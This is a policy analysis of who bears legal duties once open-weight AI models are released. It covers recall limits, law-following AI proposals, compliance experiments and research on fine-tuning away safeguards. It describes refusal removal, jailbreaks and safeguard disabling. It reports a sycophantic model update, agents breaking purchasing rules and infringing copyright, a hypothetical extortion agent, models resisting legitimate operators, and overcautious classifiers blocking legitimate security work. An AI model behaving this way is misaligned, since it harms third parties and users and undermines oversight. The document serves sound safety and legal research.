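# Who must keep open-weight AI models within the law after release

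## What a developer loses when it releases model weights

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and change. The weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and the Chinese company Moonshot all offer open-weight models, while Anthropic does not release the weights of its Claude models. Publishing weights lets outside researchers study a model closely and other people build on it. But a company that runs a model on its own servers can correct it or switch it off if people start using it to commit crimes. Once other people have downloaded the weights, the company cannot correct or switch off their copies, so legislators who want the model to stay within the law must decide who else should be responsible for keeping it there.

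### Weights, fine-tuning and access

Developers usually build a chat model in stages, each of which alters the model's weights. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does this. OpenAI starts with a pre-trained base model, which has learned general patterns from a very large body of data, and trains it further on ideal responses written by humans or existing models. The model then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it answers prompts and the developers rate its answers against several reward signals, including whether they are correct, safe and liked by users. This training makes highly rated answers more likely. A model's tendency to refuse help with a crime comes largely from these later stages, and it is stored in the same weights as the model's knowledge of chemistry or contract law.

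Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a comparatively small set of examples. A law firm might fine-tune a model on its own contracts to make it draft in the house style. Fine-tuning can also train a model to stop refusing requests. Anyone who has the weights can do either without asking the developer, and the changed model, known as a derivative, can then circulate separately from the original.

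With a hosted model, the provider keeps the weights and runs the model on servers it controls. Users send requests through a chat page or through an API, which lets other software send them. Some arrangements fall between hosted and open, but Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, use a simple division. They count a model as open if its weights are widely available, even if the developer keeps the training data and code private and sets conditions on use. They draw the line there because many of the risks people associate with open models arise when the developer gives up exclusive control over what others do with the weights. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compares a model to a helper. Some companies control your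 dealings with the helper, he says, and others offer one that "you just get to take home and do whatever you want with".

### The controls that end with release

A provider that hosts its model controls the machines that handle every request, so it can update safety filters, watch for misuse, revoke a user's access or shut the system down. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), none of these interventions is available for a model once its weights are released.

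Filtering is the most elaborate of them. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers, smaller AI systems that examine each exchange as it happens and block the answer if the request or output looks like dangerous cybersecurity work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that only requests that looked very clearly safe got through. These classifiers are separate from the model's weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes publishing classifiers with an open-weight model as valuable, but notes that anyone running the model can trivially disable them.

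Monitoring depends on records. Anthropic keeps customer data from Fable 5 for 30 days so that its staff can study jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model past its safeguards. Anthropic admits in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it has lost some goodwill with customers over the policy. Records also let a developer act against individuals. CBS News describes how Anthropic banned and reported accounts after finding that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware has no account with the developer, and the developer has no record of their use. The developer can still attach a licence or a usage policy, but it will rarely learn of a breach and can't respond to one by cutting off access. Casper and colleagues note that even researchers find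 it hard to establish how far such a model has spread and what people do with it.

A patch to a hosted model reaches every user because they all use the same servers. After releasing the weights, the developer can publish a corrected version and urge people to switch, but anyone who prefers the faulty version can keep it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that there is no way to ensure that all existing copies receive a safety update, or to roll them all back. Taking down the download page makes the model harder to find, but existing copies keep working, as do products that other firms have built on them. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) extends this point to developers whose weights leak, so a hosted provider has these controls only while its weights are secure.

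Anthropic suspects that no provider can currently make even a hosted model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so it aims to make them narrow or expensive and to shut down successful attacks quickly. Much of the value of hosting is that the provider can respond after a safeguard fails.

A developer's loss of control can help other people. In 2026, after OpenAI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, Hugging Face wanted to use AI to investigate. According to CBS News, the safeguards on closed models such as Claude Opus and Fable wrongly flagged the reverse engineering as an attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face used open-weight models.

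### Recall in practice

OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o in April 2025 shows how a recall works when the provider holds the only copy. The company began rolling out an update to the model in ChatGPT on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI watched early use for two days and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, and this change removed much of the harm at once. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

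OpenAI's checks had missed the fault. Offline evaluations looked good, the small group of users who tried the update liked it, and no test in the release process measured sycophancy. A few expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway, a decision it later called wrong. Ordinary use then exposed the fault, and the company could still act on it.

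Four months later OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b with open weights. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that determined attackers could fine-tune the model to get past its refusals, and that OpenAI would then be unable to add mitigations or revoke access. OpenAI chose the term "model card" over "system card" because many other parties would create and maintain the systems in which the model runs. Casper and colleagues compare the two cases and put downloads of gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face at over 3 million a month. They argue that OpenAI could not have reversed the release if gpt-oss-120b had had a fault like GPT-4o's, but they do not claim that it had one.

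The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 is a harder case, because the government wanted the withdrawal and the provider did not. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on June 9, together with Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards for a small group of trusted partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On June 12 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter. Ghaffary and Eastland reported for Bloomberg, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, that the letter required US permission before any foreign national could use either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

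Over the following weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, though the classifier also raises more false alarms during routine coding. The government lifted the controls on June 30 (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*), and Fable 5 came back on July 1.

National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model, and warns that the interruption could affect companies that had built Fable 5 into their own software. Anthropic complied but objected that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product from hundreds of millions of people. The letter took effect within hours because it went to a company that could turn the model off, and the company could later offer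 a repair in exchange for permission to turn it on again. A similar letter about gpt-oss-120b could stop OpenAI from distributing more copies but could not disable the ones people already had.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The inability to recall open-weight models may matter more when they are nearly as capable as hosted ones, and in August 2025 the gap was already small in some areas. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that gpt-oss-120b scored just 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model on a test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological risk.

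More recently, in the Fable 5 affair, Anthropic tested other models on the tasks in the Amazon report and found that Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi line, could identify the same vulnerabilities and produce the same demonstration of an exploit. This is weak evidence that open and closed models are equally capable. The tasks were evidently not very demanding, since every model tested produced the demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic also maintained that Mythos 5 could find and exploit vulnerabilities better than any other model, which would mean that a closed model still leads on the most dangerous work.

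Moonshot's later model, Kimi K3, comes closer. The company concedes that it trails the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI but claims, according to CBS News, that it did better than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch. That claim is the developer's own and concerns a task where its model did well. These comparisons are hard to reduce to a single time lag. Casper and colleagues cite an estimate of 6 to 12 months, but it rests on sources from 2024 and 2025, so it is weak evidence about the models of 2026. The safest reading is that in mid-2026 the best open-weight models still trailed the best closed models overall but matched or beat leading closed models on some tasks.

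A narrow gap has two consequences for the law. The *International AI Safety Report* describes broad agreement that openness should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning the harm a release adds beyond what existing alternatives allow. By that measure, one more release into a field of comparable models may add little risk, but it still adds to the stock of capable models that nobody can withdraw.

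### Law-following AI and four places for a duty

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes what staying within the law would mean for AI agents, which it defines as AI systems that can do anything a person can do at a computer, as competently as a human expert. Such agents did not exist when the paper was written. A law-following AI is an agent designed to comply rigorously with a broad set of legal requirements. It is loyal to its principal, the person who gives it instructions, but refuses to take illegal actions on that person's behalf.

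They contrast a law-following agent with an "AI henchman", which is just as loyal but obeys the law only when that is useful, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit. In one of their scenarios, criminals tell an agent to extort members of an online chat group who have recently made money in cryptocurrency, a job that a law-following agent would refuse. The agent picks a 16-year-old, buys data about him, fabricates pornographic images and threatens to send them to everyone he knows.

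The proposal does not call for perfect obedience to every law. It gives priority to the central parts of criminal and constitutional law and to basic tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs. It presents its case as strongest where AI agents exercise government power and leaves open how far the case extends elsewhere. It also predicts a market for henchmen, agents that will break the law for their principals, because a constraint that protects third parties restricts what an agent will do for its principal. Open weights make that problem worse, since a person who wants a henchman does not need to find a seller and can instead download a law-following model and try to fine-tune the restraint out of it.

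O'Keefe and colleagues identify four activities to which a legal duty could attach, and offer a sample rule for each.

| Activity | Sample rule | Fault required |
|---|---|---|
| Developing an agent | The developer must take reasonable care that the agent is law-following | Lack of reasonable care |
| Possessing an agent | Nobody may knowingly possess an agent that is not law-following, outside listed exceptions | Knowledge |
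| Deploying an agent | The deployer is strictly liable if the agent is not law-following | None |
| Using an agent | Anyone who knowingly uses an agent that is not law-following is liable | Knowledge |

Deploying an agent roughly means making it available for others to use, and they suggest that the law might cover only commercial deployment. Possessing an agent could mean possessing its weights. The rules are building blocks that legislators could enforce ex ante, before harm occurs, or ex post, after it. Road traffic law does both by requiring driving licences and imposing liability for accidents. They argue that ex ante rules may suit developers better than private users because developers are far fewer and can more easily bear the cost of compliance.

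For a hosted agent, the choice among the first three activities matters less than the table suggests. One company often develops and deploys the agent and holds its weights, so a duty on any of these activities falls on the party that can filter, monitor, patch and withdraw. Release divides the activities among different parties. The developer has finished its work and can no longer change the copies. Everyone who downloads the weights possesses them. Deployers may be companies that the developer has never heard of, in countries whose law does not bind it. The list also has no separate entry for people who fine-tune someone else's model or platforms that store the files, though either might fall under one of the four headings.

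The duty-holder for an open-weight model is the person or thing that the law requires to act and holds responsible for failing to. The duty could rest with the weights themselves, if law-following behaviour can survive in them. It could fall on the developer when it decides to release the model, while it still has full control. It could also fall on the people who modify, deploy, use or possess the model afterwards. Those who host the weights, rent out computing power, make the chips or deal with the agent as counterparties also have some control. If none of these options works, liability for harm can be assigned after it occurs.

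## Whether a model can carry a duty to follow the law

A model could carry a duty to follow the law in two senses. The law might address the model itself, so that an AI agent that commits fraud has broken a legal duty of its own. Or the law might require a person to build law-following behaviour into the model. The duty would then fall on that person, just as the duty to fit a car with working brakes falls on its manufacturer. O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to impose duties on AI agents directly and also to require people to make sure that their agents follow the law.

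The distinction matters most once the weights are public, because a duty that belonged to the model itself would apply wherever people copied the weights, including places where the developer has no influence.

### Duties without rights

Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* that AI systems do not count as legal actors today. The law is directed at human beings. It regulates a company through the people who act for it, and an animal cannot break the law. O'Keefe and colleagues propose creating a category for AI agents called the "legal actor", an entity on which the law imposes duties and whose actions the law treats, in some cases, as its own. A court could then ask whether an agent's action breached the agent's duty. A legal person, such as an adult human or a company, also has rights.

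They argue that duties can exist without rights, since rights already exist without duties. The law protects young children, people in comas, corpses and some rivers while expecting little or nothing of them, because they cannot reason about other people's rights and adjust their behaviour. On this view, the test for owing a duty should be whether an entity's behaviour responds to legal reasoning. An ordinary knife fails that test, but if a knife could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its blade, they think it would be reasonable to require it to do so. They mention slavery, the historical example of duties without rights, for completeness and reject it as a model. They also concede that people may feel strongly tempted to grant agents rights once agents matter to the economy.

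Many offences require a state of mind, such as knowing that a statement is false, and critics doubt that software can have one. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest several solutions. Courts already infer what people knew from outward evidence, and they could presume that an agent knows whatever someone has typed into it. They could also read its chain of thought, the written reasoning that some models produce before answering, although researchers are unsure how faithfully it reflects how a model reached its answer. For an open-weight model, though, only the person running it is likely to have these records. A simpler option is to forbid the conduct regardless of state of mind. An agent that never makes false statements to obtain property would then comply with the law on deceptive business practices, whatever its mental states.

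### Objections from the 2025 workshop

The proposal drew criticism from two sides at an Institute for Law & AI workshop at the University of Cambridge in August 2025. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) summarises the discussion, which involved more than forty scholars and was not meant to reach consensus.

Some participants worried that calling the agent a legal actor would obscure the developer's role in creating it. The original proposal had already addressed this concern. According to the proposal, developers and users are creating and directing a new kind of actor, and saying so openly makes it clearer that they should have to keep it lawful. If agents had no duty to obey the law, a company could replace employees, who must obey it, with agents.

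That reply works if a human duty accompanies the agent's duty, but the legal-actor category doesn't guarantee that. One idea discussed at the workshop would link the two by judging the conduct of both the agent and its developer, and holding the developer to a lower standard of care the more reasonably the agent had behaved. The worry about deflection is stronger with open weights, because the developer has already lost control of the copies and could cite the model's own duty as a reason for courts not to look beyond the model.

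Other participants thought that the proposal gave agents too few rights. To decide fairly whether an agent has breached a duty, a court might have to allow it a lawyer, an appeal and the defences available to a human defendant. O'Keefe and colleagues accept this in the proceedings, but maintain that agents could still have far fewer rights than most legal persons. They do not settle who would exercise those rights. The person running a copy of an open-weight model on a private computer is the obvious candidate, but may well want the court to blame the model.

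A more radical group favoured giving agents property rights, so that agents with goals of their own would benefit from trading peacefully with humans. The proceedings treat this as a possible fallback if nobody manages to make agents follow the law in time.

### How human agents differ

O'Keefe and colleagues support their proposal with a comparison to people who act for others. Under the US law of agency, an agent has to obey only lawful instructions. A promise to perform an unlawful act is unenforceable, and an employee who breaks the law on orders is still personally liable. Soldiers have a duty to disobey some unlawful orders, even from the commander in chief. Civil servants have a right to refuse unlawful orders, though its extent is unclear. A client cannot release a lawyer from the rules of the legal profession.

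A person's duty to follow the law stays with them when they change employers. If a bookkeeper leaves an honest firm for a dishonest one, the new employer can tempt, threaten or dismiss her, but it cannot edit her character before she starts work. If she gives in and breaks the law, the state can fine or imprison her, and a conviction may then keep her out of positions of trust. In the United States, for example, people with felony convictions generally cannot join the FBI or the armed forces.

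The new principal of an open-weight model has far more power over it. The principal can copy the model, write new standing instructions and train it further until its refusals weaken or disappear. How much effort this takes depends on the safeguard. There is also little way to punish the model, since it has no savings or career to lose and deleting one copy leaves the others running. O'Keefe and colleagues note in the proceedings that an agent designed only to do what its principal intends would lack a human agent's fear of prison or disgrace. They see this as a reason to build lawfulness in beforehand instead of relying on penalties afterwards. That reasoning is sound when the designer keeps control of the agent, but anyone who downloads open weights can also change the model's design.

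Two legal forms described in *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) may be better precedents than the employee. Spanish law recognises "entities without legal personhood", which include investment funds and the communities of owners in shared buildings. The British form is the authorised unit trust, a type of collective investment fund. Neither is a legal person, but claimants can sue them and regulators can impose sanctions on them, in the British case through the trust's manager or trustee. The funds hold assets separate from those of their managers and need a regulator's approval before they operate. An AI agent could take a similar form, with a developer or administrator to represent it and a reserve of money or computing credit from which to pay fines.

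These precedents make duties without full personhood look workable, but a fine is effective against a unit trust because the trust has money, and the regulator can enforce it because it knows who the manager is. A copy of gpt-oss-120b on a stranger's computer has no assets of its own and no registered manager. Hernandez Delgado also describes a draft scheme by the law professor Gabriel Weil that would reward agents for keeping their contracts. Human intermediaries would hold the contractual rights and informally promise to pass the benefit on to the agent. This scheme also depends on identifiable people who deal with a particular agent over time.

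### Copies and derivatives

If a legislature declared that a particular open-weight model owed a duty to follow the law, it could easily extend that duty to every unaltered copy. Enforcing the duty would be harder. If one copy took part in a fraud, the others might well do the same under the same instructions, because their weights are identical, but they would not yet have done so. Banning every copy would penalise people who use the model honestly, while banning only the copy involved would achieve little because its owner could download another.

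Derivatives raise a deeper problem. O'Keefe and colleagues propose that an entity counts as a legal actor if it can reason about its legal duties and change its behaviour accordingly. They add that agents can conform to the law at least if they are aligned to it. Fine-tuning might leave a model able to explain the law but remove its tendency to follow it. If such a derivative is no longer a legal actor, the duty disappears in the cases that most worry legislators. If it is still a legal actor, it owes a duty that nothing in its training will lead it to perform. A human criminal also ignores the law, but the prospect of punishment can still give him a reason to stop.

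Hernandez Delgado comes closest to proposing a rule for derivatives. In the Spanish version of the scheme, significant retraining could trigger a fresh compliance review. In the British version, a material change to the weights would need the regulator's approval. Both rules assume that the operator will apply for permission. Someone who fine-tunes a model at home to remove its refusals is unlikely to apply. If the authorities catch that person, they will sanction the person and not the model, so in practice the duty would be on the modifier.

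The idea that an agent can break the law is still useful as a standard. A legislature that orders people to make their agents follow the law has to define what counts as a violation by an agent, but it can do this without making the agent a legal actor. Kolt and colleagues suggest designing AI systems to follow the rules that would apply to them if they were human, whether or not those rules bind them. Two US state laws, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act, already use this approach. The risks they cover include conduct by a model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it. For open-weight models, this approach provides most of what legal-actor status would, and it leaves the enforceable duties with people.

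### Copyright choices by unmodified models

People can try to build law-following into a model whether or not it owes a duty, and researchers can measure the result. *Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) tested 11 models, four of them open-weight, on commercial jobs in which the agent had to choose a main image for a company's web page, a design for T-shirts and caps, or illustrations for an investor pitch.

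The pool held 100 public-domain photographs from the US National Park Service and 100 copyrighted ones from a commercial stock library. The researchers matched the two sets so closely that an agent could not tell them apart by sight, but it could read the copyright notice in a file's metadata. Suitable public-domain photographs were always available, so no agent had to infringe copyright to finish the job.

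Each task came with four kinds of request. One was neutral, one reminded the agent to respect copyright, one stressed that the user was in a hurry, and one said both that the user was in a hurry and that licences did not matter. The researchers ran each combination 240 times and gave equivalent tasks to 176 people without legal training. The table shows how often agents and people chose a copyrighted picture, as a range from the lowest to the highest rate across models and tasks.

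| Request | Open-weight models | Closed models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 44.6–50.4% | 37.9–44.2% | 33.3–40.0% |
| Respect copyright | 18.3–25.0% | 9.6–17.5% | 0–6.6% |
| Hurry | 47.5–55.0% | 40.0–47.5% | 33.3–38.5% |
| Hurry, and ignore licences | 51.7–66.7% | 19.6–37.5% | 46.2–50.0% |

An agent that picked a picture at random from this pool would infringe about half the time, so the open-weight models did little or no better than chance when given a neutral request. The highest infringement rate, 66.7%, came from Meta's Llama-4-Scout when it was preparing an investor pitch for a user who had dismissed licensing. Rates that far above half are puzzling, because an agent that ignored licences should infringe about 50% of the time.

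Every closed model, by contrast, infringed less often when the user dismissed licensing than when the user did not mention it. Hui and colleagues suggest that any mention of copyright, even a dismissive one, may make these models more careful, or that safety filters may override the instruction. Their experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

They also read 100 violations by GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Opus and the open-weight Qwen-3VL. In about 45%, the agent never opened the metadata. In another 25%, it read the notice but used the picture anyway, sometimes because it assumed that anything in the project folder was already licensed. In only about 10% did the agent recognise the risk and put the user's wishes first, which suggests that much of the lawbreaking was careless rather than defiant.

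All three tasks in the study require the model to choose pictures under one country's copyright law, and the newest models tested date from December 2025. The study also cannot show that openness causes the difference between open-weight and closed models, because the open-weight models may have been less capable. GPT-4o, the oldest flagship among the closed models, had the worst record in that group, which fits this explanation.

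### A purchasing rule under pressure

A second experiment gives a less clear picture of open and closed models. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested 12 models, ten of them open-weight, as a purchasing assistant in a simulated company. An employee asked the assistant to choose a supplier of toner cartridges. Its standing instructions described a state regulation concerning the use of suppliers certified to ISO 14001, an environmental standard, for purchases over $1,000. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, while an uncertified one charged $2,800 and offered better quality and faster delivery.

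The researchers varied how the instructions phrased the rule and what they disclosed about fines. Across these conditions, the models chose a certified supplier between 43.5% and 89.5% of the time. When the instructions stated that the regulation "requires" certified suppliers and mentioned no fine, ten of the 12 models complied every time. When the instructions described the regulation neutrally, compliance varied more. Qwen 3.5 Flash still complied in 100% of runs and gpt-oss-120b in 96%, but GLM 4.7 Flash, also open-weight, complied in only 19%. The two closed models, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash, complied in 60% and 40% of runs, less often than eight of the ten open-weight models. Two closed models are too few to reverse the copyright result, but their results make it hard to claim that open-weight models are generally less likely to follow the law.

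Disclosing a small fine often made compliance worse. Under the strict wording, compliance by Google's open-weight Gemma 4 fell from 100% to 48% once the instructions mentioned an unlikely audit and a $2,400 fine. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to an earlier study of day-care centres, where parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they treated it as a price.

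Workplace pressure reduced compliance more. When a manager had authorised the assistant to use any supplier, compliance fell to zero in 15 of the 48 combinations of model and fine level. Under the neutral wording with a small fine, compliance fell to 9% or lower in every model when an employee claimed to be facing a deadline. When the researchers then added an instruction to follow all laws regardless of what the user asked, compliance recovered fully in Qwen 3.5 Flash, reached 45% in gpt-oss-120b, and stayed at zero in DeepSeek V3.2.

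The assistants' written reasoning mentioned the regulation in 96% of 6,743 violations. A company could therefore catch most of the violations by checking its logs, provided that it kept them and was willing to check.

The headline range needs care because in a third of the basic conditions, the instructions stated that certified suppliers were not mandatory, so choosing another supplier was hardly lawbreaking. The researchers also ran each combination only 25 times, which leaves individual percentages uncertain by roughly ten points either way, and they left out replies that named no supplier. The assistant could see the rule, so the experiment tested whether a model obeys a rule that someone has pointed out, while the neutral requests in the copyright study tested whether it looks for one unprompted.

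### Why defaults matter

Fine-tuning can change any of these tendencies, but removing a safeguard takes effort and a motive. A small business that downloads a model to design web pages probably has no wish to infringe copyright and no reason to retrain the model, so it will use the model as released. A model that checks licences by default would help such a business, even if it did nothing to stop a determined criminal. Nobody knows how many users are in this position, because developers cannot observe what happens to downloaded copies.

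In the copyright study, an instruction to respect copyright cut the open-weight models' violations by about half or more. The provider of a hosted model can put that instruction in every system prompt, but the developer of an open-weight model can only recommend it, because whoever runs the model writes the prompt. A developer who wants an open-weight model to check licences every time therefore has to train it to do so without a reminder.

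Businesses that want a lawful model cannot easily tell which one to download. Okamoto and colleagues found that neither benchmark scores nor developers' descriptions of their training predicted which models would comply. A company could choose between two popular models on price and unknowingly get the one that stops following rules whenever someone mentions a deadline.

Strict defaults also have drawbacks. In the workshop proceedings, O'Keefe and colleagues warn that people often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws, and that a model that refuses too much becomes less useful without becoming safer. An annoyed user of a hosted model can complain or leave, but a user of an open-weight model can also switch to a derivative from which someone else has removed the refusals, including the sensible ones.

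### Which country's law to build in

A developer that wants a model to follow the law has to decide whose law the model should follow. Kolt and colleagues list several candidates, including the law of the place where the system operates, where its servers, developer, deployer or user are located, or where the people it affects live. They leave open whether legislators, courts, developers or users should choose. They suggest that a system could work out the applicable law from location data, account information and contracts, then consult a regularly updated database of that country's rules.

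Each of these methods needs a cooperative operator. Even hosted providers can lack the information they need, as Anthropic did when it could not check the nationality of Fable 5's users. An open-weight model depends on the person running it for this information, and that person can leave out the database or name whichever country has the most convenient law. Training cannot fully replace this information, because the weights contain nothing about a statute passed after training ended.

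The developer could train the model to follow the law of the developer's own country everywhere. This is simple but gives some users the wrong answers. The copyright study, for instance, applied only US law, and Hui and colleagues point out that British copyright doctrine differs. The model could instead follow the law of whatever country the user names. This is more flexible but easier to manipulate, and the model could end up enforcing repressive laws. Kolt and colleagues base their case for using law on the legitimacy of rules made through accountable democratic institutions. On that argument, a model has little reason to enforce the rules of a government without such institutions.

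A narrower option is to build in only prohibitions that most legal systems share. Murder, assault, extortion and theft, the crimes listed in the California and New York statutes, are an obvious starting point. O'Keefe and colleagues also give priority to the central parts of criminal law, and a model can refuse to help with extortion without information about its location. These prohibitions would not cover copyright or environmental purchasing, the two areas the experiments measured. For those, the deployer would have to supply the local rules, and the developer could at most train the model to ask where it is operating and look for the rules that apply there.

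Even a short list needs interpreting. Before release, the developer has to decide how far the model should follow a law's wording and how far its purpose. Hernandez Delgado warns that a model trained on the wording may look for loopholes, while one trained on the purpose needs the kind of contestable moral judgement that following the law was supposed to avoid.

Constitutional law is the hardest kind of law to build into a model, because limits on officials differ so much between countries. Yet O'Keefe and colleagues consider their case for law-following AI strongest for agents that exercise government power. A government that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can tell the model which constitution applies and what it permits, and the developer cannot correct what the model is told.

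## How well built-in law-following survives modification

After a developer chooses which law a model should follow and trains it to do so, anyone who downloads the weights can train it again. Whether the model still follows the law then depends on how the original training changed it. Researchers have studied this mainly for dangerous biology and refusals of harmful requests. They did not measure law-following itself, so applying their results to it takes some inference.

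### Knowledge, ignorance and dispositions

Training can give a model knowledge, such as what counts as fraud or how a virus spreads. A developer can also leave material on a subject out of the training data so that the model doesn't learn it. A disposition, by contrast, is a tendency to behave in a certain way, such as refusing an order to defraud a customer. A model without that disposition could recite the fraud statutes and still write a fraudulent letter.

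Removing a disposition can take little training because the model has little to learn. A model that refuses to explain something often already contains the information, so further training only has to stop the refusal. According to research summarised in *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), as few as ten examples can be enough. Safety training, which usually comes after pretraining, mostly changes the first few words of a model's answers and depends on a small fraction of the model's neurons. The paper also describes theoretical work suggesting that fine-tuned models tend to slip back towards what they learned in pretraining.

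Restoring missing knowledge takes more work. Someone has to find accurate material on the subject, prepare it and train the model on it until the model has learned it. For a subject such as virology, that person may need to be an expert or hire one.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI researchers further trained a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b to comply with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its scores on general benchmarks. The researchers assumed an attacker who could spend a million dollars or more on computing, but that budget also covered attempts to make the model better at biology and hacking. Removing refusals alone evidently costs less, since Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their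 safeguards.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, some with special defences, and found that every one could be made to comply with harmful requests while keeping most of its abilities.

People can also remove a disposition by accident. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, warn that fine-tuning on harmless, widely used datasets can weaken a model's safeguards. A law firm that trains a model on its own contracts could make the model less reluctant to break the law without noticing.

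Built-in dispositions can also be hard to override. *Alignment Inertia* (2026) found that some of a model's decisions resist a legitimate operator's instructions, and that fine-tuning sometimes increased this resistance. An honest deployer might therefore be unable to correct a model's mistaken view of local law through written instructions, even though someone willing to retrain the model can still remove its refusals.

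### What Deep Ignorance found

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues provide the best evidence that a model's ignorance can last. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, all far smaller than gpt-oss-120b. They wanted the models to know nothing that would help someone build a biological weapon, without losing any other ability.

The researchers filtered the training data in up to two stages. A keyword search flagged any document that contained at least two suspicious terms, such as "pathogen". A small classifier then checked the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

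To avoid handling dangerous material, the researchers measured knowledge with a public multiple-choice test whose harmless questions cover closely related biology. The original test was easy to game, since choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with 25% for blind guessing. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a second version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the second version. They showed no overall loss of general knowledge or common sense.

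The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by training them on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of scientific text on the subject. This training ran for up to 10,000 steps, each of which adjusts the weights once. The filtered models resisted substantially throughout, lasting more than ten times as long as models whose developers had added safeguards after training.

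For comparison, the team tested circuit breaking, which developers apply to a finished model to scramble its internal processing of dangerous material.

| Challenge | Filtered training data | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on unrelated text | Holds | Fails quickly |
| Further training on text about the missing subject | Substantial resistance up to 10,000 steps | Fails much sooner |
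| The answer appears in the prompt | Fails | Holds |
| Further training, and the answer appears in the prompt | Fails | Fails |

The main weakness of filtering is that a filtered model can still use the removed information if it appears in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when shown the relevant abstract with each question. An agent that can search the web could fetch such material itself. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could also run the search without the model, so the model may add little in such cases. Casper and colleagues suggest that a model without specialist knowledge might also search badly, since human experts search for specialist information better than laypeople do, but as far as they know nobody has tested this in large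 models.

The team also tried to strengthen the models' ignorance of biological threats by training them on false information about the subject. This was not clearly better than filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores.

The longest attacks in *Deep Ignorance*, at ten thousand steps, took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands more at little extra expense. They think good training data is the more serious obstacle. The harmless dataset they used and its tests cost over $200,000 to make, and a dangerous one would probably be harder to assemble. Casper and colleagues are less confident. They warn that an attacker may need only minutes and tens of dollars to overcome resistance to thousands of steps, and that nobody knows how much of a barrier the data presents. "Minutes" looks too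 low for the longest attacks in *Deep Ignorance*, but the computing is cheap by either estimate.

The models were also weaker than other open models of similar size and had no training as chatbots or agents. The researchers acknowledge that a cleverer attack might have recovered more of the filtered knowledge. There is therefore good evidence that filtering delays the recovery of specialist knowledge in small models, but much less evidence that it prevents recovery in large ones.

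### Why filtering failed in gpt-oss

OpenAI had less success with filtering in a much larger model, gpt-oss. The company reused the filters it had built for GPT-4o to remove hazardous material, especially on biological weapons, and cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not gone through the same cut. They trained both models to stop refusing so that the comparison would show what each knew. On biology, gpt-oss did about as well as its general ability would predict, but it should have done worse if the cut had worked.

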